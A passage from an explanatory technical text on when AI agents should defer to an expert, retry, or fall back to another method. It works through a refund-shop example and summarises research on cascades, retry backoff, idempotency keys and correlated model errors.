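The thresholds so far depend on the clerk being equally reliable on every case. Suppose she knows electronics well and jewellery badly. The agent is 70% likely to be right about a returned camera and 70% likely to be right about a returned ring, so paying at once has an expected cost of $24 in either case. The clerk is right about cameras 98% of the time, so sending her the camera case has an expected cost of $4 plus 2% of $80, or $5.60. She is right about rings only 60% of the time, so sending her the ring case would have an expected cost of $4 plus 40% of $80, or $36. The shop should send her the camera case but not the ring case, even though the agent is equally unsure about both.

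*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule for two models used in turn. A case should go to the second model when its chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of using it, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. Here review costs 4/80 of an error, or 5 percentage points. The difference is 28 points for the camera and minus 10 for the ring, so the rule favours review only for the camera.

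A threshold on the first model's confidence is still good enough if ranking cases by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by this difference. That holds when the second model has the same error rate on every case. It can fail when the second model is a specialist, as with the clerk, or when the records used to judge the answers are partly random, so that neither model can do better than chance on some cases. The first model has low confidence on those cases, so they go to the second model, and the shop pays for another answer that is no more likely to be right.

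An agent partway through a task has another reason to look beyond its risk of failure, because its earlier actions may have made the task impossible for anyone to complete. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines the intervention value of a response as the expected outcome, after costs, of using it in the present state. In the paper's main experiments, a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0. A handoff to an expert subtracts 0.05 and each step subtracts 0.01.

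An agent may face two tasks that it would fail 80% of the time if it carried on. Ignoring step costs, carrying on is worth 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, in both. In the first task, an expert would succeed 90% of the time, so a handoff is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.05, or 0.75. In the second, the agent has already ruined something it needed, and an expert would succeed only 10% of the time, so a handoff is worth −0.85 and the best choice is to quit. A system that uses only the 80% failure rate has to treat the two tasks alike.

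Better calibration can't fix this. Recalibrating might turn every 80% into 70%, but the two tasks would still have the same score. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks described earlier. A standard correction cut the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on the corrected confidence were no better than before. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, the best action was to intervene in 46% and to quit in 48%.

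Shaikh reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule for choosing between models. His analysis assumes that the larger model has the same chance of success on every case. Under that assumption, the system needs to know only the small model's chance of success, so it makes sense to focus on estimating it well. If the helper's success varies from case to case, as it did in ALFWorld, even a perfect estimate of the agent's own chance is not enough.

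### Training on the results of intervening

To learn intervention values, a system needs to know what each response would have led to from the same state. An ordinary log contains only the result of the response the system chose. To get the other results, Zhang and colleagues replayed an agent's run up to a chosen point, checking that each step matched the original. From there, they let the agent continue in one copy and called in an expert in another. They scored quitting as zero. They used the results to train a controller, a small program that chooses between continuing, calling an expert and quitting. In use, the controller chooses based only on the run so far, without trying out the alternatives.

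The researchers measured regret, the average gap between the result of the chosen action and the best result among the branches. Two small open models did the household tasks, and the test covered 84 tasks kept out of training. Every controller had the same 26 facts about the run, the same learning method and the same way of turning a score into an action. The controllers differed only in the label that the score was trained to predict.

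| What the score predicts | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail if it carries on | 0.513 |
| Value of carrying on | 0.451 |
| Value of intervening minus value of carrying on | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert will succeed | 0.124 |
| Value of intervening | 0.094 |

Changing the label from failure to the value of intervening reduced regret by about four fifths. Nothing else differed between the two controllers, so this is strong evidence that failure was the wrong thing to predict in this setting. In a further comparison, the failure score had the unfair advantage of thresholds chosen using the test results, but it still had more regret than a score trained on interventions without that advantage (0.275 against 0.229).

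The difference between the two values measures how much the expert adds, but it did worse than the value of intervening alone, apparently because it doesn't show when quitting is the best choice. If carrying on is worth −0.9 and a handoff −0.3, the expert adds 0.6, but quitting is better than either. The expert also adds 0.6 if the values are −0.4 and 0.2, but then the handoff is best. A controller that estimated both values separately had the lowest regret, 0.069, though it also used a different rule for choosing the action.

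The expert in these tests makes the result look better than it would with a person or a language model in that role. It was a planner built into the simulation, which carried out its plan until it had solved the task or reached the 20-step limit. It failed only if no plan existed from that state or too few steps remained. When a rescue was possible, it was almost always worth the 0.05, and a failed rescue usually meant that the task was past saving. A controller could therefore gain a lot by telling the two kinds of state apart, and could also use the value of intervening to judge when to quit. Human clerks and language models also fail for reasons that have little to do with the state of the task.

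Zhang and colleagues weakened the planner in two ways. When they replaced 10% to 40% of its steps with random ones, the scores trained on interventions kept their lead. When they stopped it after two or three steps, those scores did worse on average than the failure score, and only the controller that estimated both values still did better than the failure score. Each version of the planner had only six runs, so the individual figures are rough.

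### Results with a real handoff

The researchers also tested the approach live, with GPT-5.4 in place of the planner. After every step, the controller could let the small model continue, hand the task to GPT-5.4 permanently, or quit. The researchers trained the controllers on branches that used this same handoff, then froze them and ran them on 300 new household tasks. In this test, the controller trained on interventions used the facts about the run directly instead of reducing them to one score.

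| Policy | Handed off | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand off | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Hand off when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Controller trained on interventions | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.020 |

The controller trained on interventions succeeded more often than the failure-based one, 45% against 37%, with about a quarter fewer handoffs. It led in all six runs. It also beat the policy of always handing off, so the stronger model was not always the better choice.

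The result is modest in absolute terms. Quitting every task at the first decision would have scored −0.010, only 0.030 less than the best controller. Quitting is attractive here because a failure lowers the score as much as a success raises it. Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error for the 0.030 gap, and they can't say how much of the improvement came from better handoffs and how much from quitting at better moments.

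The gains were much smaller on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was to have the same model work out its answer again. On this second attempt, the model used a calculator program for school mathematics (GSM8K) or a search for questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). Training on interventions reduced regret from 0.423 to 0.394 on the mathematics questions and from 0.436 to 0.417 on the factual ones, though the second difference is small enough to be due to chance. Choosing carefully when to retry can't help much if a second attempt by the same model rarely improves the answer.

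The researchers tested whether the weak intervention was the cause by recalculating the results as if the second attempt always gave the right answer. The gain from the better controller rose from 0.028 to 0.127 in mathematics, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on the factual questions. The mathematics result is consistent with a weak intervention, but on the factual questions the failure score may already have contained most of the information needed for the decision.

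The recalculation also gives Chow's rule. With a helper that is always right, only the agent's own chance of failing varies from case to case. A right answer was worth 1 and a wrong one −0.5, so an error cost 1.5, and the check cost 0.1. The best policy is to check whenever the chance of failure is above 0.1/1.5, or about 7%. This is the same as checking whenever confidence is below 1 − R/E, where R is the cost of a check and E is the cost of an error.

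Branching is practical only where a system can replay its runs. In the household simulation, collecting both branches took about twice as long as letting the agent carry on alone. In a separate test, a quarter of the extra branches kept 92% of the gain. A shop can't replay a real customer's request to try both a refund and a refusal, but it can have the clerk decide a random sample of requests without seeing the agent's answers, then check both sets of decisions once the facts are known. For a single refund decision, that would show whether the clerk is about equally reliable on all requests, in which case the simple threshold is enough, or whether some kinds of request should not go to the clerk.

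## When to try again

A second attempt costs little ($0.10 in the refund example), but it helps only if something can change between attempts. An overloaded service may recover within a second, but a model that gave a wrong answer may give another for the same reason. If a payment request got no reply, the payment may still have gone through, so the agent may not need to repeat it.

### Waiting out a transient fault

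A program that immediately retries a failed call to an overloaded service makes the overload worse. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because each one takes more of the server's time to improve one calling program's chance of success. This does little harm while failures are rare, but during an overload, retries can keep the load high long after the original cause has gone.

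Exponential backoff makes the client wait longer after each failure, usually up to twice as long as before. But if 1,000 clients fail at the same moment and all wait exactly 50 milliseconds, they retry together and overload the service again. Jitter spreads them out by making each wait partly random. Brooker argued for combining the two in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (2015), published on the blog of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. He looked mainly at programs that compete to update the same data, but in a follow-up, *Jitter* (2015), he wrote that the lessons apply to distributed systems in general.

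AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the current formula for its software kits, the libraries that other programs use to call its services:

wait = r × min(20 seconds, b × 2ⁿ)

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1, and n is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second, and so on. The base b is 0.05 seconds after a connection failure or a general server error, and 1 second after the service refuses a call because it is receiving too many. On November 10, 2026, AWS made this version the default for the kits that support it.

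Suppose the refund agent looks up an order and the database refuses the call for that last reason. With made-up random numbers, and ignoring the time the calls themselves take, the attempts might go like this:

| Attempt | Longest possible wait | Random number | Actual wait | Time since first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None | 0 s |
| 2 | 1 s | 0.7 | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
| 3 | 2 s | 0.3 | 0.6 s | 1.3 s |
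| 4 | 4 s | 0.9 | 3.6 s | 4.9 s |

Most AWS software development kits stop after three attempts by default. The two waits between attempts together add an average of 1.5 seconds after a refusal of this kind and 0.075 seconds after a connection failure. These settings suit faults that pass almost immediately. A ten-minute outage will outlast them, so the agent will need a different response.

Vercel, a cloud-hosting company, cites Google Cloud's June 2025 outage as an example of what happens without jitter (random delays). Parts of Google's system restarted at the same time and overwhelmed the database they depended on. Vercel says recovery took about 2 hours and 40 minutes in the worst-affected region and about 40 minutes elsewhere.

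The client also needs a time limit after which a slow call counts as a failure. If the limit is too short, the client repeats calls that were about to succeed. Amazon's engineers choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and set the limit to the time within which 99.9% of calls normally finish.

### Retry budgets

Even with backoff and jitter, too many clients may retry at once. A retry budget limits the total number of retries. Each AWS client starts with 500 credits and uses 14 for a retry after a connection failure or server error, or 5 after a refusal for too many calls. If the retry succeeds, the client gets those credits back. A call that succeeds the first time adds 1 credit, up to the limit of 500. When the credits run out, the client still makes first attempts but reports errors immediately instead of retrying.

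AWS says that with three attempts per call, the balance of retry credits starts to shrink when about 22% of calls fail with server errors. That figure fits a service where each attempt has an independent 22% chance of failing, so most first retries succeed and recover the credits they used. If the same calls fail on all three attempts, each call uses 28 credits, which take 28 ordinary successes to replace. The balance then shrinks once more than 1 call in 29, or 3.4%, fails. The budget therefore cuts off retries much sooner when they aren't working.

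*Handling Overload*, a chapter of Google's book on running reliable services, describes two limits Google places on retries. Each request gets at most three attempts, and a client can retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. If a data centre is rejecting most requests, the first limit alone lets traffic grow to almost three times its normal level. With both limits, traffic grows to only about 1.1 times that level.

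Google's engineers also retry immediately when only a few servers are overloaded, because a repeated request will probably reach one with spare capacity and backoff would waste time. If most of the servers are overloaded, the service returns a "don't retry" error. Only the layer of software directly above the failure should retry, since attempts multiply when several layers each repeat the call.

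AI agents need a shared retry budget for the same reason. AWS's guidance for agents, *Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures*, recommends one limit for each run and another for all concurrent runs. Without the shared limit, a shop with 500 agents that may each retry twice could send its order database 1,000 extra calls during a single fault.

### Actions whose outcome is unknown

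If the agent sends $80 and gets no reply, it can check the records for the payment before it retries and risks paying twice. If it finds nothing, the payment may have failed for good, may still be in progress, or may have gone through but not been recorded yet.

An idempotency key makes a repeat safe. It is a label that the client attaches to a request, and a service that supports such keys will not act again when it receives the same request with the same label. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, tested how language models handle this situation in software tasks such as publishing a release. Applied to the refund, their analysis gives these results:

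| Response when the lookup finds nothing | Payment failed for good | Payment still on its way | Payment made but not visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with the original key | One payment | One payment | One payment |
| Repeat with a new key or none | One payment | Two payments | Two payments |
| Leave the matter open | No payment | One payment | One payment |

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified if the service guarantees that repeating the request with the original key has no further effect. Without that guarantee, the agent needs proof that the first attempt ended without taking effect and can't take effect later. A retry that breaks this rule may still turn out well, as the first column shows, but the agent couldn't have known that it would.

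Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose a procedure that they call verify-before-retry. For the refund, it could work as follows:

1. Before the first attempt, create a key for this refund and save it with the exact amount and recipient.
2. Send the payment with the key.
3. If no clear reply arrives, wait briefly and look up the payment. Check the amount, recipient and status, because an incomplete record may exist.
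4. If the payment is there and complete, record the refund as paid and stop.
5. If the lookup is inconclusive, wait and look again.
6. If the lookup finds no payment, send the same request again with the same key.
7. Look up the result of that attempt too. If it is still unclear when the attempts run out, leave the case open and report that the outcome is unknown.

The last step is an addition to the printed procedure, which never checks the result of its final retry and so would report a failure even if that retry had worked.

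When the service enforces the key, the lookup only saves an unnecessary request. The lookup matters much more when the service doesn't support keys, but then it can't make the retry completely safe. Liu and colleagues cite a proof of this by Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. However long the agent waits before concluding that the payment failed, that payment could still arrive after the agent has paid again.

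### Results from 300 simulated runs

Mansoor and colleagues tested their procedure with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, in a simulator that lost replies, delayed records and left some actions half done. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The agent used the procedure in half of the runs. In the other half, it was instructed to repeat a failed call, without a lookup or a key.

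| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates, direct retry | Runs with duplicates, verify first | Success, direct retry | Success, verify first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

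Duplicates fell in all six comparisons. But each percentage comes from only 25 runs, and two of the six reductions narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0502 and 0.0622), although Mansoor and colleagues describe them all as significant. The improvement in success is clear only for the customer task at the high fault level.

The 100% success rates are also less impressive than they look because they include runs with duplicate actions, which made up a fifth of the verified customer runs at the high fault level. The printed success test checks whether the account is active, not how many messages the customer received. The duplicates also show that the keys didn't stop every repeat.

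In a separate set of runs, an agent that used the lookup after an unclear reply but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time and produced duplicates in about 20% of runs. The corresponding figures were about 72% and 28% for the full procedure, and 58% and 42% for direct retry. Most of the benefit seems to come from finding out that the action has already happened.

### How a key can fail to protect

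In Mansoor and colleagues' design, software computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and a "timestamp bucket", which is a block of time. A retry that falls into the next block therefore gets a different key. For example, if each block lasts ten minutes and the agent sends a payment at 10:09:50 and again at 10:10:20, the two requests have different keys and the service may pay both. The key can also change when a model rewords an e-mail before sending it again, because the details have changed. Saving the original key and request for retries avoids both problems, provided that the service still has the key stored. The imaginary service in RetryBench keeps keys for 24 hours, so a retry two days later would have no protection.

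Li's results suggest that dropping or changing an action's key when repeating it causes real duplicates. According to Liu and colleagues, the agents in Li's study made 432 repeats with the original key when the first attempt took effect late, and none produced a duplicate. The duplicates came from repeats with a missing or changed key.

RetryBench shows that an invalid key's label can lead a model to choose it over the correct one. In the 960 decisions that tested how models handled keys, the prompt explained the rules, gave the original key and, in most cases, also showed an invalid one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in only 10 of 40 cases when the invalid one was called a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was called an "Alternative key string". With three further phrasings of each kind, Luna reused the original in 27 of 120 and 113 of 120 cases, respectively.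 Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose the original key every time. All three models ran with reasoning switched off.

A third label, "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)", produced no unsafe retries, but Luna left the task unfinished in 18 of 40 cases when it could safely have completed it. A test that counted only duplicates would not have detected these unfinished tasks.

In the other 768 decisions, no key was available and the order of the options varied. Terra and an older model, GPT-5.4, chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first. Neither the label nor the order should affect whether a shop pays a customer twice. The simplest solution is to have ordinary software attach the saved key, so the model never has to choose one.

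A good score on a single decision doesn't guarantee safe behaviour over a whole task. Sol made no mistakes with keys in RetryBench, but in Li's longer tasks it duplicated the action in 65% of the late-effect cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in 25%. The two tests used different tasks and rules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Why wrong answers tend to recur

Suppose an agent solves 70% of its tasks on the first try, and a perfect check is available to identify right answers. If every try had an independent 70% chance of success, the agent would solve 97.3% of the tasks within three tries (1 − 0.3³). But suppose a fifth of the tasks are impossible for the agent, and each try at the others has an independent 87.5% chance of success. The agent would still solve 70% of the tasks on the first try (0.8 × 0.875), but only 79.8% within three.

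| Try | Independent: chance that this try works | Independent: solved so far | A fifth impossible: chance that this try works | A fifth impossible: solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 91% | 29% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 70% | 97.3% | 5% | 79.8% |

The chances for the second and third tries apply only to tasks that the agent has not yet solved. After one failure, two thirds of the unsolved tasks are impossible, and after two failures, 94% are, so each failure is evidence that another try won't help.

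The shop can use these chances to decide when to stop. If each try costs $0.10 and a success saves a $5.60 review by the clerk, a retry is worth making when its chance of working is above 1.8%. The third try is above that threshold, but the fourth would have only a 0.7% chance, so the shop should stop after three.

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) collects results for three AI agents that write software. A task counts as solved if any attempt solves it.

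| Agent and attempts | First attempt | All attempts, if independent | All attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent, three in a row | 76.1% | 98.6% | 81.2% |
| USEagent, five fresh starts | 33.2% | 86.7% | 49.5% |
| OpenHands, five fresh starts | 26.8% | 79.0% | 44.1% |

Retries helped all three, but much less than they would if attempts were independent. The 98.6% figure implies that about 1 task in 70 would remain unsolved, but the actual rate was nearly 1 in 5.

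### A fresh start or the same conversation

Yang explains the Verdent result by context contamination. A failed attempt stays in the text that the model reads, and its mistakes make the next attempt worse. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every later one with a lower probability p₁, so the chance of success within K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1).

With p₀ at 76.1%, Yang calculates that p₁ must be 11.3% to produce the measured 81.2%. The formula's close match to the data is almost guaranteed, because Yang fitted one unknown parameter to one number. The same two percentages would appear without any contamination if 18.8% of the tasks were impossible for Verdent and it solved the others 93.7% of the time. USEagent and OpenHands also fell far short of the independent prediction, even though they started afresh each time. Yang attributes their shortfall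 to differences in difficulty between tasks, which could also explain some or all of Verdent's.

Contamination may still be real. Yang cites practitioners' reports of agents that kept using a bad address because it was in their own history. But Yang's advice that clearing the history always helps follows from the model's assumption that a failed attempt can only make the next one worse. The history can also contain information the agent needs. If the order database returned "no such order number", an agent that starts over without this message may look up the same number again.

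Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) come close to comparing long and short histories in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each problem used an earlier answer. With the full history at every step, the model got 67 of 70 final answers right and read about 35,000 tokens per chain. When it received only the earlier results it needed and a verifier checked each step, it got all 70 right with about 3,200 tokens per chain. The experiment shows that a long history can greatly increase the number of tokens a model reads, but the verifier may account for the difference in accuracy, and the experiment didn't begin with failed attempts.

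A fair test of whether a failed attempt contaminates the next one would copy each failed run, continue one copy with its full history, and restart the other with only the original task and the error message. Until a team has such results for its own agent, restarting seems a reasonable default when the error message is reliable, because it keeps that message and drops the reasoning that led to the mistake.

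### Asking a model to correct itself

A model can also reread its answer and revise it. If it has no new information, the revision may spoil a right answer as well as repair a wrong one. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the revision corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision raises accuracy only if

(1 − p)c > ps.

If an agent is right 90% of the time, self-correction improves its accuracy only when c, the share of wrong answers it corrects, is more than nine times s, the share of right answers it spoils. The rerun in the refund example met this condition because it corrected 20% of wrong answers and spoiled 1% of right ones. If an agent is right half the time, c only has to be larger than s. Self-correction therefore becomes harder to justify as the first answers get better, unless the model can identify which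 answers need correcting.

A retry is more likely to help when the agent has external feedback, because it can limit its revisions to answers that fail a test. Mansoor and colleagues note that methods such as Reflexion, in which an agent plans its next attempt using feedback on the last failure, can repair a bad plan. But if a payment has already gone through, sending it again under a better plan still creates a duplicate.

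### Retrying until a weak check accepts the answer

The calculations about repeated tries assumed a perfect check. Suppose instead that the check accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until an answer is accepted. If 30% of tries succeed, the check accepts on average 30 right answers and 7 wrong ones per 100 tries, so 19% of accepted answers (7 of 37) are wrong. If only 5% of tries succeed, it accepts 5 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones, so 66% of accepted answers are wrong.

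| Chance that one try is right | Accepted answers that are wrong | Average number of tries until acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 19% | 2.7 |
| 5% | 66% | 6.9 |
| 0% | 100% | 10 |

Zhao and colleagues prove the general formula, which also covers checks that reject some right answers. In the 5% case, adding a second check with independent mistakes would cut the share of wrong answers from 66% to 16%, though the agent would need about 17 tries on average.

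The formula also assumes that every try has the same chance of success. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate on an arithmetic task varied sharply between steps, so a single average didn't describe its behaviour. Such differences matter because hard cases get more tries, and on each try the weak check may accept a wrong answer.

The earlier agent, which cannot do a fifth of its tasks, is an example of how much damage this can do. Suppose it now has the weak check, the clerk handles each case still open at the end for $5.60, and each wrong answer the check accepts costs $80. These figures leave out the small cost of computing.

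| Tries allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Sent to the clerk | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 3.0% | 27.0% | $3.91 |
| 2 | 77.9% | 4.9% | 17.2% | $4.89 |
| 3 | 78.8% | 6.5% | 14.7% | $6.06 |
| No limit | 78.9% | 21.1% | 0% | $16.90 |

Three tries were worthwhile with a perfect check, but with this one the shop should send the case to the clerk after the first rejection. A second try produces more right answers, but it also turns some visible failures into wrong refunds, which cost much more than a review. With no limit on retries, the agent eventually gets a wrong answer past the check on every impossible task, and the shop records all of those tasks as passed.

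### Repeating only part of a task

If an agent fails late in a long task, it may not have to start from the beginning. It can check its work at intervals and return to the last point that passed. Frequent checks are expensive, while rare ones mean that a single mistake wastes more work. For n steps with an independent error rate ε, Zhao and colleagues give the expected cost of checking every k steps as

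(n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^(−k),

where c is the cost of a check and a step costs 1. This assumes a perfect check.

In their arithmetic task, GPT-6 Astra made mistakes in about 4.9% of steps, and a check cost 0.874 times as much as a step. For a 16-step chain, the formula gives a total cost equal to about 32 steps if the agent checks every step, 24 if it checks every four, and 38 if it checks only at the end. In a test on 100 new chains, checking every four steps failed once and had a measured cost of 25.2, in line with the researchers' forecast. Checking was easier than it would be in most tasks because ordinary software had first combined each group of steps into one expression.

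Going back to an earlier point works only if the steps since then can be undone, so a refund agent should check its work before it sends the payment.

### Conditions for retrying and stopping

| Situation | Retry if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Transient fault | The fault usually passes quickly, the call is safe to repeat, and the retry budget allows it | The service reports a general overload, the attempts run out, or the answer would arrive too late to be useful |
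| Unknown outcome | The original key still protects the request, or the service confirms that the first attempt ended and can't take effect later | A lookup finds the completed action, the key may have expired, or the outcome is still unclear after the last lookup |
| Wrong answer | The agent has new information or a real chance of a different result, and the check rarely accepts wrong answers | The same error returns, or the next try is likely to cost more than it saves |

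To set the limit for wrong answers, the shop needs separate success rates for second and third tries, each measured only on cases where the earlier tries failed. Someone should also review a sample of the answers that the check accepted on a later try. These come disproportionately from hard cases, so an estimate based on the check's error rate on first tries will underestimate how many are wrong.

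## When to fall back to another method

A fallback can work when another retry would not, because the second method may not have the same weakness as the first. If the order database is down, the agent may find the price in the customer's e-mailed receipt. But the second method can also fail in its own ways, and it is usually worse in some respect, since otherwise the shop would have used it first.

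| Fall back to | What the shop gives up | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| An equal substitute, such as a similar model from another company | Little on each case, but it has two systems to maintain and test | The substitute has different weaknesses and room for the extra work |
| A weaker model | Accuracy, mainly on hard cases | A worse answer is better than none, or the weaker model is safer for this request |
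| A stronger model | Money and time | The stronger model is right where the first is wrong, and the damage is not already done |
| A fixed rule | Judgement about the individual case | The rule's mistakes are cheap, as with the capped store credit, and its facts are correct |
| A safe stop | The task itself | Stopping does less harm than carrying on, and the system can still reach a safe state |

The choice of fallback also depends on which part has failed. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* advises teams to design a separate fallback for each of an agent's abilities. If a tool fails, the agent tries an equivalent tool, then a reduced service, and finally hands the task to a person. If the language model is unavailable, the agent switches to another model. If several agents fail to coordinate, one agent does a smaller version of the job. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03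 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends keeping the order of substitutes in the shared list of tools instead of in each agent's code, so a team that replaces a tool only has to update that list.

### How often both methods fail

When the first method gets a case wrong, what matters is how well the second does on cases of that kind. Its average over all cases can be a poor guide. Suppose the first method fails on 10% of cases and the second on 20%. The share of cases on which both fail is

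P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed).

If the first method fails in 10% of cases and the second in 20%, and the failures are independent, both fail in 10% × 20%, or 2%, of cases. If the second method instead fails in 70% of the cases where the first one fails, both fail in 7% of cases.

| Result per 100 cases | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
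| Both methods fail | 2 | 7 |
| Only the first fails | 8 | 3 |
| Only the second fails | 18 | 13 |
| Neither fails | 72 | 77 |

The fallback can succeed on eight of the ten cases where the first method failed if the failures are independent, but on only three if the two methods tend to fail on the same cases. Testing each method separately would give the same two failure rates either way, so it couldn't distinguish between these situations.

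These figures also assume that the shop always knows when the first method has failed. Suppose its check catches 80% of the failures and wrongly rejects 20% of the right answers, and that these mistakes are unrelated to how the second method performs. If the two methods fail independently, switching corrects 6.4 wrong answers per 100 cases and replaces 3.6 right answers with wrong ones. If they tend to fail on the same cases, it corrects 2.4 and replaces 2.6, so the shop would do slightly better without the fallback.

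If an outage makes the first model unreachable, however, the second model receives the usual mix of cases, including easy ones, so its overall failure rate of 20% is the right figure to use. A backup can therefore protect well against outages but poorly against wrong answers.

There is good evidence that different systems tend to fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 separately written versions of one program and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

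The 60% measures how alike two wrong answers are, but the shop needs to know how often the backup fails when the agent has already failed. The figure still suggests that buying the backup from another company won't by itself make its mistakes independent. To estimate the backup's failure rate, the shop can run it on 100 past cases that the agent got wrong. If it fails on 70 of them, the true rate is probably between about 61% and 79%.

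Some causes of shared failure are within the shop's control. Two models that read the same faulty order record will probably both go wrong. A rule based on price and date would use that record too, but a persuasive letter from the customer can't change its result. Changes are another common cause. AWS gives each group of its data centres separate power and networks, and its infrastructure teams avoid updating several groups at once, because any change can introduce a fault. The shop could also avoid changing the instructions for its main model and its backup on the same day.

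### Sending only the hard steps to a larger model

A model cascade runs a cheap model first and calls an expensive one only when the cheap one seems likely to be wrong. FrugalGPT, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou released in 2023, was an early cascade for language models. It scored the cheap model's answer and passed the question to a more expensive model if the score was too low.

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, applied the idea to each step of an agent's run. At every step, the small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. The system then calculates how uncertain the model was about the words of that action:

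u = −(1/L) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L),

where L is the number of tokens in the action and p₁ to p_L are the probabilities that the model gave them. Dividing by L means that a long action doesn't look uncertain merely because it is long. For an action of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, u is about 0.34. If u is above a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

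The researchers set the threshold by running the small model alone on 100 tasks and choosing the value that would have led to about five calls to the large model per task. They measured uncertainty in the action because it predicted wrong steps better than uncertainty in the reasoning before it. On 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had judged right or wrong, the formula scored a wrong step higher than a right one about 68% of the time when applied to actions and about 62% when applied to reasoning.

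The main tests used 400 of the household tasks in ALFWorld and 200 tasks in MiniGrid, where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. These are the results with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one:

| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | MiniGrid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 68.3% | $9.22 | 85.5% |
| Small model, with random steps to the large one | 77.0% | $14.15 | 93.0% |
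| Small model, with uncertain steps to the large one | 80.8% | $16.25 | 95.0% |
| Large model only | 78.3% | About $45 | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, the cascade used the large model for only about 15% of steps, yet it did as well as the large model alone at little more than a third of the cost. The cascade scored 2.5 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance. On MiniGrid, the cascade did worse than GPT-5.2, failing 5% of tasks compared with 1%.

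The cascade costs about s + dl, where s is the cost of using the small model alone, l is the cost of using the large model alone, and d is the share of steps that go to both. With the ALFWorld figures, that is $9.22 + 0.15 × $45, or about $16, which is close to the measured cost. The cascade is cheaper than the large model alone when d is below 1 − s/l, which is about 80% here.

Most of the gain seems to come from having a better model take some of the steps, whichever they are. Sending random steps to GPT-5.2 gave 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained on ALFWorld. The uncertainty score may account for the remaining 3.8 points, but that difference is within the margin of error. Piatrashyn and colleagues report that the score beat random choice for every pair of models they tried, which makes a real advantage more likely. A team should include random handovers in its own tests before it builds anything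 more complex.

Another weakness is that handovers can come too late. On ALFWorld, most calls to the large model came late in the run. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that in failed runs, the small model grows more uncertain the further it follows a bad path. By the time the large model takes over, the small model may already have taken a step that can't be undone.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

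Engineers of control systems have a design for this problem, the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The machine normally runs on a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove is safe. A monitor watches the machine and, when necessary, gives control to a simpler controller that performs less well but that engineers can verify thoroughly. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control rules of the older 747. The general name for such designs is runtime assurance.

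A state is safe if no accident has happened yet, and a safe state is recoverable if the simple controller could take over and prevent one. Not every safe state is recoverable. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) one metre from a wall has not crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller while the machine is still in a recoverable state.

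For the car, the distance needed to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a),

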